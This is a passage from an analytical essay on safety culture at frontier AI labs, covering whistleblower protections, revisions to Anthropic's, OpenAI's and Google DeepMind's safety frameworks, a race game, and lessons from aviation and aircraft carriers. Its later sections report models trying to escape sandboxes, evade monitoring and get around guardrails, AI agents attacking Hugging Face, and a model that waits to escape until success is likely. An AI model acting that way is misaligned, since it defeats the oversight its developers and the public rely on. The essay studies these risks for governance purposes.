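The labs' frameworks make their strongest promises, which Stelling and colleagues scored highly, to employees who report that the company has broken its own rules. Anthropic's anonymous channel, for example, is for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee who thinks a launch is dangerous even though it follows every rule can still argue with her managers, but these promises don't cover her objection.

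Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage safety warnings. This promise is broader because it also covers what people say in public after they leave. It would protect a former employee who criticized a launch that had followed the policy. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, so such a promise is worth having in writing.

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical risks when they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and keep their officers and directors informed of the reports. Stelling and colleagues note that these developers' published frameworks must cover models used only inside the company. The law could help safety staff raise concerns about a model still in training, but it would do less for an engineer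 on another team, who may not be covered.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers culture in more detail. Signatories are expected to assign responsibility for severe risks throughout the company and to promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions and report concerns without retaliation. SB 53 and the Code both make it safer for staff to object, but neither gives safety staff a veto, so managers can still overrule them.

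A government might be able to stop a dangerous training run if nobody inside the lab can. Wiblin reports that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill under which only the Commerce Secretary could seek a halt, from a single court in Washington. The government would have to prove an imminent risk, and each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, which would have undone much of California's SB 53. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite that part. Wiblin thinks that under the draft, Anthropic would in practice mostly have decided for itself whether to stop. He grants that the company has reason to distrust the Trump administration with broader powers.

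The proposal is relevant to the safety culture ladder because it shows how much Anthropic would rely on its own judgment. A lab that wants it to be hard for outsiders to stop a launch or a training run has a stronger duty to show that someone inside the lab can do so.

### What a resignation shows

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic knowledge. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in the post announcing his exit. But he did not leave as a whistleblower, since he told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he was worried pressure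 to move fast could make teams skip steps in the future.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, which limits what he could have seen. His resignation is good evidence that someone who helped build these models thinks the race is reckless, but it does little to show that Anthropic ignored a warning.

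*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. A senior employee would be unlikely to write that at a company that punished bad news. But Hubinger was conceding that the problem remained unsolved, and Anthropic went on building more capable models. His reply shows that employees can share bad news at Anthropic, but not that the company acts on it as a generative one would.

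Mrinank Sharma's exit fits the idea of a blocked channel somewhat better. He led Anthropic's safeguards research until February 2026 and suggested in his farewell letter that it had been hard to ensure the organization's principles guided its actions, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Unlike Coxon, he had worked on the problem he described, but he did not name a decision that anyone could check.

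A resignation is most revealing when the person first raised a specific problem inside the company and can say what happened next. Robinson's comes closer to this than Coxon's, since he described how the pace of work left his team no time to make big changes. The number of resignations is much less useful, because Anthropic and OpenAI have hired many people who worry about AI, and more of them will resign publicly than at a lab that never hired such people. The lack of public resignations over safety at xAI may only mean that few people there would resign for that reason.

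Many employees object without leaving. Wang says that she and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development, and she guesses that they make up 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab staff. Wiblin argues that this gives employees power that doesn't appear in any framework, because the labs fear losing people they can't easily replace. If he is right, safety staff may be able to delay a launch by threatening to leave together. On the upper rungs of the ladder, a warning changes the decision without staff having to bargain or make threats.

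## Whether framework revisions show learning or erosion

Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late, and in the next version of the policy it doubled the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says in its version history that it wanted to avoid rushed tests of lower quality. This may well be true, but a company that simply found the old rule inconvenient would have made the same change and could have given the same reason.

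Labs on very different rungs of the safety culture ladder will revise their frameworks. Staff at a proactive company rewrite procedures when they find a weakness, while managers at a company lower on the ladder may do so because the procedures have begun to get in the way of a launch. Outsiders have to look at the circumstances of a revision to tell why it was made.

### Questions to ask about a revision

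Barkett and colleagues proposed looking at what prompts a lab to revise its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. They want to see a change log that explains each change, because without one outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. The table combines these tests with three others.

| Question | Sign of learning | Sign of erosion |
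|---|---|---|
| What prompted the change? | A test result, an incident or new research | A rival's move or an approaching launch |
| Was the old rule about to bind? | No, or the new rule is stricter | Yes, and the new rule is easier to meet |
| Can outsiders check the new commitment? | More easily, because it gives names, numbers or dates | Less easily, because words like "appropriate" replace them |
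| Did the lab publish its reasons and a change log? | Yes, including for what it removed | No, or only for what it added |
| Did outsiders review the revision? | Yes, and they could publish their objections | No |

Reasons and change logs are the easiest of these signs to fake, since a company can write a plausible explanation for almost any revision. Timing is harder to disguise. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against the theft of its more dangerous models. The standard had already left out highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the revision extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect the same month, so it lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it, though it did publish a marked-up copy of the policy showing the change.

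Erosion can also happen without any visible edit. Stelling and colleagues argue that if a lab states how much risk it will accept, outsiders can see when it starts to accept more, but none of the twelve companies stated this well.

The plainest candidate for erosion is xAI's removal of its specific thresholds, although nobody has shown that Grok 4's test results caused the edit.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

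Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

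The pledge to pause always had an exception, which grew over time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace its history up to February 2026. The last row of the table comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026.

| Version | When Anthropic said it would pause | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
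| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | When it couldn't provide the required safeguards | It might require less if another developer passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it doesn't | No commitment to pause in other cases |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0 | In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing" |

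Williams and Freund of GovAI describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if its rivals did less. It now starts from a lower level and promises more only if its rivals do more or if it is clearly ahead.

Those conditions will be hard to establish. To count as in the lead, Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. It admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

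In return, Anthropic took on two new duties. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety targets that it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. These reports cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risks, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

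Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It weakened its promises about future models, most clearly on security. Anthropic used to require protection against theft by governments at its highest AI research threshold, and now only recommends it to the industry.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic describes the problem as one of collective action. If it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

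Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different main reason. Speaking only for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says the old policy had design flaws that were distorting the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, at enormous cost, so he felt great pressure to conclude that none had. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

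He also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone else into acting. He describes a "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot yet show that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-resourced randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped work in this zone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

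His argument about pressure is persuasive and fits the ladder well, because a rule that makes bad news ruinous encourages the self-satisfaction that Hudson finds in calculative companies. Removing the consequences is one way to protect the measurement, but Anthropic could also have let someone with no stake in the result decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

### The critics' answer

The critics mostly accept that Anthropic should not pause just because an old document requires it, but they object that people relied on the promise to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects the evidence. In an earlier exchange, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had rebuked someone for doubting that the policy set clear conditions for a pause, and quoted its words "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum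 LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out.

Hubinger replies that he had only said the policy made its lines clear, not that the lines would never move. He adds that such policies were supposed to lead to regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic is responsible for this, but points out that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* answers that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then commitments altogether.

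Mowshowitz's narrower point is harder to answer. Version 2 let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival had already reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, because Anthropic's own model would then add little danger. Version 3 lets Anthropic relax them even if its model is the first to reach that level.

Williams and Freund say that if collective action is the problem, as Anthropic claims, the company should push hard for strong regulation, and its efforts seem to fall short of that. The draft bill it circulated, which would have barred states from requiring safety plans, supports their criticism. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks the debate paid too little attention to money, since Amodei and Karnofsky's family stand to become very rich when Anthropic goes public. That financial interest is a reason to want outsiders to check the company's argument,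 though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### What the questions show about version 3.0

The old rules were close to taking effect when Anthropic replaced them. On February 10, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic announced that it had judged Claude Opus 4.6 not to have crossed its next threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Version 3.0 dropped the entry-level researcher threshold and kept only the higher one.

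That looks bad, but the lower threshold would not have forced a pause. Anthropic already had the required security and would mainly have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. It was already voluntarily publishing sabotage risk reports on similar questions. The thresholds with more demanding requirements were further off, so the old rules were not yet stopping Anthropic from doing anything. But Karnofsky says the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing those thresholds within two years, and he thought that changing the policy at the last possible moment would send a worse signal.

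The new version is harder to check in one respect, because outsiders could have noticed a broken promise to pause, whereas almost any decision is compatible with a promise to weigh benefits against risks. The Roadmap's goals make the new version easier to check in other respects, but so far they make up for little of this. By April 2, five weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, though Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

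The Risk Reports are more useful because they give outsiders an argument to test. In May, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported one of its claims, which was possible only because the company had written the claim down. Version 3.0 required an outside review only when a report covered a highly capable model and was heavily redacted. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request reviews in other cases and approve the reviewers.

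Later edits have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report. But version 3.0 promised the final unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, while version 3.4 promises them only to a group of at least 200 employees. Anthropic has also replaced its promise of "separate internal reviewers" with a promise to ask for internal feedback.

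Anthropic explained its revisions well, publishing its reasons, a change log and every earlier version. Its version history links to marked-up copies of the smaller revisions but not of version 3.0, which it describes as a comprehensive rewrite, so readers have to compare the texts themselves. The board approves revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the policy doesn't require anyone outside the company to review them.

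This evidence supports placing version 3.0 on the calculative rung, with moderate confidence. A reactive company would probably not have rewritten its rules before they caused trouble, or explained the change at such length. But giving up a stated consequence for a dangerous test result weakens the link between measurement and action that a calculative system needs to be more than paperwork. The proactive element is the reporting on unreleased models, which Anthropic introduced five months before the Hugging Face attack showed why it was needed.

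Anthropic's conduct since then has been better than its framework requires. Six weeks after dropping the pledge, it held Mythos Preview back from general sale. This is consistent with Mowshowitz's view, as he has more hope for the stands a lab takes in the present than for its promises about the future.

### Whether the early promises were unrealistic

The usual defence of a weakened framework is that the original promises were specific but impossible to keep. Karnofsky makes the best case for it by contrasting such promises with ambitious but achievable ones, such as the old policy's requirement that Anthropic make its models hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He believes the company would not have managed this without something like the policy, because the work depended on many departments with other priorities.

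Karnofsky sees no plausible way to protect the models against theft by governments in the time available without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it by a similar amount. Staff facing such a remote goal either considered desperate measures or made small improvements and hoped they would not have to meet it soon.

Anthropic's words count against this defence. In May 2025, it wrote in version 2.2 that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It had not yet defined the safeguards for its higher thresholds in any detail, so the sentence may not have covered them. But it had already said that the highest AI research threshold would require protection against state-level thieves. Karnofsky says he had begun to push for the change by then. He also says he had thought from early on that this level of security would be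 out of reach if AI advanced very quickly, and had expected the companies to "figure something out".

He cites a RAND study which found that its highest security level, SL5, is not currently possible. Anthropic generally recommends the level below, SL4, to the industry, so the study doesn't show that SL4 was unachievable.

More importantly, the defence doesn't apply to the pause. Anthropic could always have stopped training more capable models, however hard it was to secure them. The pledge to pause was meant precisely for the case where the safeguards proved too difficult. Karnofsky objects that pausing would do no good while rivals continued, which is an argument about competition rather than feasibility.

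The defence also complicates using the frameworks to place labs on the ladder. Karnofsky doesn't believe such a policy will lead any frontier company to pause on its own for long. If he is right, the thresholds of 2023 to 2025 were not quite the decision rules they appeared to be, and the labs were less firmly calculative in those years than their documents suggested.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals and its changes after the attack

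OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Under the second version, published in April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

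This revision looks more like erosion than learning, because it makes a competitor's conduct a reason to do less. The timing also suggests erosion, since OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology three months later, so its requirements for dangerous models were about to matter. But outsiders could check whether OpenAI had announced an adjustment, and the other conditions are stricter than anything in Anthropic's version 2 clause. The clause is weak evidence for the calculative rung, because it shows only what OpenAI wanted to be free to do, and when Astra approached the Critical threshold, the company added safeguards instead of relaxing them.

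The revisions that followed the Hugging Face attack had a clearer cause. When OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, it gave the attack as a reason for urgency, which is fairly firm evidence for placing it on the reactive rung. But by November it had also added safety reviews that made its rules stricter for the whole of development. That is closer to learning, because a purely reactive company would have repaired its test environments and left its other rules alone.

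In September, it also proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. These would put the burden of proof on the developer. They would also be easier to check than a threshold the company applies in private, provided outsiders can read and reject them. But safety cases are easy to propose, and Hudson recalls that most of the ones petrochemical companies wrote after Flixborough went unused.

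Anthropic has moved away from the same idea. Karnofsky contrasts a safety case, which is meant to show that a company has met a standard, with a Risk Report, which only has to describe the risk. He expects people to be more honest when they don't have to reach a particular conclusion. OpenAI would have to deal with the same pressure, most obviously by having someone outside the launch team judge the argument.

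### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind strengthened some parts and weakened others. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with extending the framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used internally. It made these additions months before Gemini reportedly broke into three companies, so no known accident of that kind prompted them.

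The same version no longer names the company's three internal councils. Outsiders can ask whether a named council met and what it decided, which they can't do for an unnamed "governance function". An internal reorganization could explain the edit, and the company could have said so in one sentence of a change log.

Google DeepMind's position on pausing had begun to soften earlier. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, it said it would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its use of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

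Version 3.0 is weak evidence for the calculative rung. It lists more dangers in advance, as a good calculative company would, and choosing them took some foresight. The missing names make it harder to tell whether anyone has to act on the results.

### The call to restore the pledges

The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute told Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0 of its framework and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". It asked OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and to notify the authorities when a model crosses one, but did not ask it to restore a pledge.

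The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent members of its panel share its concerns. Readers can still see that the pledges became weaker by comparing the old and new texts, which are public. The panel's leanings matter more for the claim that the labs should restore the earlier pledges.

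Restoring the old wording would probably achieve little at Anthropic. The company has publicly explained why it would not want to pause alone, so few people would believe a new promise to do so. Williams and Freund suggest smaller commitments, such as minimum staffing or funding for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain capability level. Anthropic could keep these promises whatever its rivals did, and outsiders could tell if it broke them.

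## Whether a lab racing on capability can reach the higher rungs

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it did not want to stop alone while its rivals carried on. If that reasoning is sound, it applies to any delay for safety, since a lab that delays is at a disadvantage when its competitors don't. Yet a company on the upper rungs of the safety culture ladder would routinely accept such delays. Racing to build more capable models before rivals do might therefore keep a lab on the calculative rung or below, however much its staff care about safety.

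Companies on the proactive and generative rungs habitually put safety before production when the two conflict. The argument that a racing lab can't reach those rungs is that it can't form this habit. The organizations that have formed it understood their hazards, used technology that changed slowly, had spare capacity and answered to outside rules, while AI labs explore systems that nobody fully understands, replace them within months and lose ground whenever they wait. Part of this argument draws on Barkett and colleagues, who think competition in AI has few precedents outside wartime because rivalry between the United States and China adds to rivalry between companies. They don't mention the ladder, so the conclusion about its rungs is an inference.

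### What it costs to wait

A small game with invented numbers helps show when a lab loses by being careful, though its results are not estimates about the real labs.

Two equal labs each have a finished model, which they can release now or test for three more months. Their customers are worth 100 points in total. The labs split them evenly if both release now or both wait, but if only one releases now, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Waiting costs a lab 5 points in lost sales. A model released without the tests has a 20% chance of causing an accident, with a loss of 30 points for the lab and 100 for outsiders, so the expected loss is 6 points for the lab and 20 for outsiders. This example assumes that the tests remove the danger completely.

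| Lab A | Lab B | Points for A and B with no rule | Points for A and B with an expected penalty of 25 for skipping the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 45 and 45 | 45 and 45 |
| Releases | Waits | 64 and 25 | 39 and 25 |
| Waits | Releases | 25 and 64 | 25 and 39 |
| Releases | Releases | 44 and 44 | 19 and 19 |

With no rule, each lab does better by releasing, whatever the other does. It gets 64 points instead of 45 if its rival waits, and 44 instead of 25 if its rival releases. So both release and get 44 points each, although they would have got 45 each if both had waited. Outsiders face an expected loss of 40 points that they would have avoided if the labs had waited.

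Releasing is worth 19 points more than waiting in either case. A lab that releases gains or keeps customers worth 20 points and avoids losing 5 points to delay, but it loses 6 points to the risk of an accident. Any shared rule with an expected penalty above 19 points makes waiting the better choice. Under the 25-point penalty in the table, both labs wait, and each is one point better off than in the race. If inspectors caught only half of the offenders, the penalty would have to be more than 38 points.

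The result also changes if one lab is so far ahead that no customers would leave during a delay. That lab would lose 5 points by waiting but avoid an expected loss of 6, so it waits even without a rule. Anthropic's current policy fits this, since it commits the company to pause when it has a clear lead. Liability could have the same effect on closely matched labs. If a lab had to pay for the harm to outsiders as well as its own losses, its expected loss from an accident would rise from 6 points to 26, just enough to make waiting worthwhile.

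A lab whose staff counted harm to outsiders as their own loss would wait too, even without the threat of a lawsuit. We could reasonably call its culture generative. But if its rival released early, this lab would earn 25 points to the rival's 64 and have less money for its next model. The race therefore doesn't prevent a lab from putting safety first, but after a few rounds a lab that does so might no longer be a frontier developer.

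*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Stafford and colleagues, models a race with features of both an arms race and a patent race. In their model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging labs to deploy less mature systems sooner.

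The invented game can reproduce this odd result. Suppose the leading lab had planned to wait but finds a cheap fix that halves the chance of an accident. Its expected loss from an accident falls from 6 points to 3, which is less than the 5 points it would lose by waiting, so it releases at once. Outsiders, who would have been safe if the lab had waited for the tests, now face a 10% chance of an accident. Safety research can therefore lead a lab to release sooner without making the public safer, which is one more reason not to infer a high rung from a large research program.

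Labs have sometimes lost less by waiting than the argument implies. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic earned money from the partners who used Mythos Preview. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Indian Express that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company has done so, but mostly since its agents attacked Hugging Face. It would have to keep doing so through a year without such an incident to show that this is a habit.

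The need for money makes such a habit harder to keep. *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an essay that Interconnects published after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, argues that labs come to behave like ordinary technology companies because they need enormous sums for their next models. It argues that investors will provide around $100 billion only to a company that looks normal. The essay predicted that OpenAI would go public and other labs would find a large buyer. Anthropic instead filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, according to Fortune, but it still needs investors.

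### What the most reliable organizations had

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study organizations that had far fewer accidents than one would expect from the work they did. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a California electricity company. This research led to the idea of the high-reliability organization, which Hudson places at the top of the ladder.

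An aircraft carrier's flight deck is crowded with fuel, weapons and running engines. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts report that even the lowest-ranking sailors on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations if they saw a danger. *The Arrogance of Optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1995) gives an example. A seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool, which a jet engine could have sucked in. His superiors diverted the planes already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended him at a ceremony on deck.

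These organizations put safety first by habit, and their conditions clearly helped. The Navy had flown jets from carriers for decades, knew the damage a loose tool could do, and could land its planes elsewhere. It had no customers to lose to a rival, air traffic control was a public service, and the electricity company was a regulated monopoly, so none of them lost business by being careful.

The Berkeley group chose these organizations because they were already reliable, so its research can't show which conditions a company could do without. Stable staffing, however, turned out to be unnecessary. Carrier crews change constantly, and many people on deck are young and new to the job, so the Navy has to keep retraining them. A lab with high staff turnover could presumably do the same.

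The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good organization could be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at Three Mile Island, he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled one, steps follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow added that the two properties call for opposite kinds of management, since complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgment, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled procedures.

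The attack on Hugging Face was complex in Perrow's sense because agents that were supposed to be isolated took part in it together. The September failure was less tightly coupled, since staff had time to stop the training run by hand. A lab can loosen the coupling further by running fewer agents at once or making them wait for permission. Perrow's theory therefore gives a lab a reason to redesign its systems as well as improve its culture.

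In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare Perrow's theory with the Berkeley group's. The weapons had never caused an accidental war, which seemed to support the Berkeley group's theory of high reliability, but Sagan found many more close calls than the public had known about. In the 1960s, for example, the Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed on the sea ice a few miles away. If it had hit the base and a nuclear weapon had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

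The bomber was a backup, so the example is a reason for caution about Robinson's call for more layers of protection. An AI monitor of an AI agent can also fail, possibly for the same reason as the agent's other safeguards. Sagan's close calls show that somebody has to think through how backups could go wrong, not that backups are useless.

### Airlines compete under shared rules

Airlines lack most of the advantages that the carriers had. They compete hard on fares, many have gone bankrupt, and a grounded aircraft earns nothing. Yet flying on a large airline is extremely safe, because regulators have taken many safety decisions out of the competition. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each type of aircraft and limits how long pilots may work. If it finds a dangerous fault in one type, it can order every American operator of that type to inspect or repair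 it. Such an order works like the shared rule in the two-lab game, because an airline that grounds its planes to comply knows that rivals with the same planes must do so too.

Aviation also sets a very high standard of evidence. Its design target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as Navaie (2026) notes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. A fleet of 1,000 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 333 years to fly that many hours. Navaie doesn't propose this figure for AI, because AI has no long accident record to calculate one from, its failures are poorly defined, and the systems keep changing. Instead, he takes from aviation the principle that a company should need stronger evidence when the possible harm is worse or harder to undo. He sees adopting stricter standards as a coordination problem, since whoever adopts them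 first is at a disadvantage.

The minimum standards shared by all labs include ways to learn from incidents. Barkett and colleagues want an AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people in American aviation report problems anonymously and without blame. Such a system would help a lab like Alder, which looked more dangerous than Birch in our hypothetical example because it was more open about its incidents.

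Competition can still weaken minimum safety standards. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing could have designed a new aircraft, but modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper. If the FAA certified the modified plane as a 737 variant, Boeing's customers would also avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. The FAA's rules remained in force, but the agency depended on Boeing's staff to apply them, and a regulator of AI labs might depend even more on the companies. As Barkett and colleagues point out, people learn to evaluate frontier systems largely by building them, so most of the experts work at the labs.

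The history of aviation shows that competing companies can achieve very high reliability where outside rules are strong. Governments can write such rules for the labs too, so this is the easiest gap in the argument to close. In an interview that Talking Points Memo discusses, Robinson argued for regulating advanced AI much as governments regulate nuclear power and aviation.

### Free research and strict operation

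The labs work with systems they don't fully understand. OpenAI put an account of its own research under the heading "Intellect we don't fully understand". The systems also change quickly. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks apart, so a team studying the first thoroughly might not finish before the second came out.

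But novelty doesn't rule out a generative culture as Westrum defined it. His definition depends on how information flows, and an organization can share unwelcome news freely without stable technology. Sharing such news matters more in research than in most work, because a scientist who hides a failed experiment leaves her colleagues to repeat it. Hubinger's public admission that Anthropic had no plan yet would be normal at a good research institute.

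Racing does more damage to this kind of culture through secrecy. A company whose lead depends on the design of its models has to restrict who knows that design. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may also make others afraid to talk. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue from early nuclear history that secrecy can badly damage an organization's deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires.

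The secrecy may also fail to protect a lab's lead. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz also reviews, looked at how Soviet spies undermined the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that key ideas would leak from an AI project with similar security and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end. A lab could therefore harm its own culture through secrecy without getting the lead that would allow it to slow down.

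Hudson asks for more than Westrum does because he also requires the great discipline of a high-reliability organization. A lab where everyone openly discussed a badly configured network, but nobody fixed it because the next launch was due, would meet Westrum's definition in one respect but fail Hudson's.

A lab could try to combine freedom in research with discipline in operation. Aircraft makers do something similar. Their engineers can try strange designs on a computer or in a wind tunnel, where failure does little harm. Test pilots then take the real aircraft to higher speeds in small, planned steps and turn back if the instruments show a problem. An AI lab could let its researchers try almost anything on small models with no network access. For large training runs and agents that use tools, it would require a shut-off that staff had tested, a network that someone had tried to break out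 of, and a named person who could stop the work. OpenAI has moved in this direction by requiring a safety review before each new stage of development.

Research and products are harder to separate in AI than in aviation, because a model still in development can affect systems outside the lab, unlike an aircraft design in a wind tunnel. A lab that applied its strict rules only to products would have missed both the Hugging Face attack and the September failure. It would be better to base the rules on what a model can do and what it can reach, whether or not anyone plans to sell it.

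Much of this discipline takes little time. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that Robinson also cites Anthropic's admission that wrong settings had switched off some of its safeguards. A second engineer could check the settings before each test in a few hours, and hardly any customer would change suppliers over such a short delay. Testing an automatic shut-off would take longer, but far less than the three months in the game. Several of the failures of 2026 therefore look preventable with delays too short to decide a race. People were in a hurry because of competition, but that doesn't excuse a lab for skipping these checks.

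### Harm that leaves no second attempt

Other industries learned their discipline from accidents, but Robinson warns that a lab that loses control of its AI may get no second attempt. According to Tom's Hardware, he thinks losing control would do much more harm than any single meltdown. Navaie adds that engineers can't ethically test a system to failure if that failure could harm all of civilization.

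The worst case in AI has not happened yet, which makes the higher rungs both more necessary and harder to reach. A reactive lab would act too late, and a calculative one would set its limits from experience that doesn't include the worst case. But people in other industries formed their safety habits partly because they had seen what happened without those habits. Lab staff have to take seriously a danger that they have never seen and that many of their colleagues doubt.

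Near misses can replace some of the missing experience. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models tried to get around their guardrails, escape from test environments or evade monitoring. It also says Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. If every run carried that risk independently, at least one attempt would be more likely than not after 46 runs. Tests often tempt a model to misbehave, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower, and an attempt may fail. Still, a lab that runs thousands of agents has to plan for attempts as routinely as an airline plans for engine failures.

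However, what people learn from near misses mainly applies to similar failures. A model that didn't try to escape until it was likely to succeed would provide no near misses to learn from.

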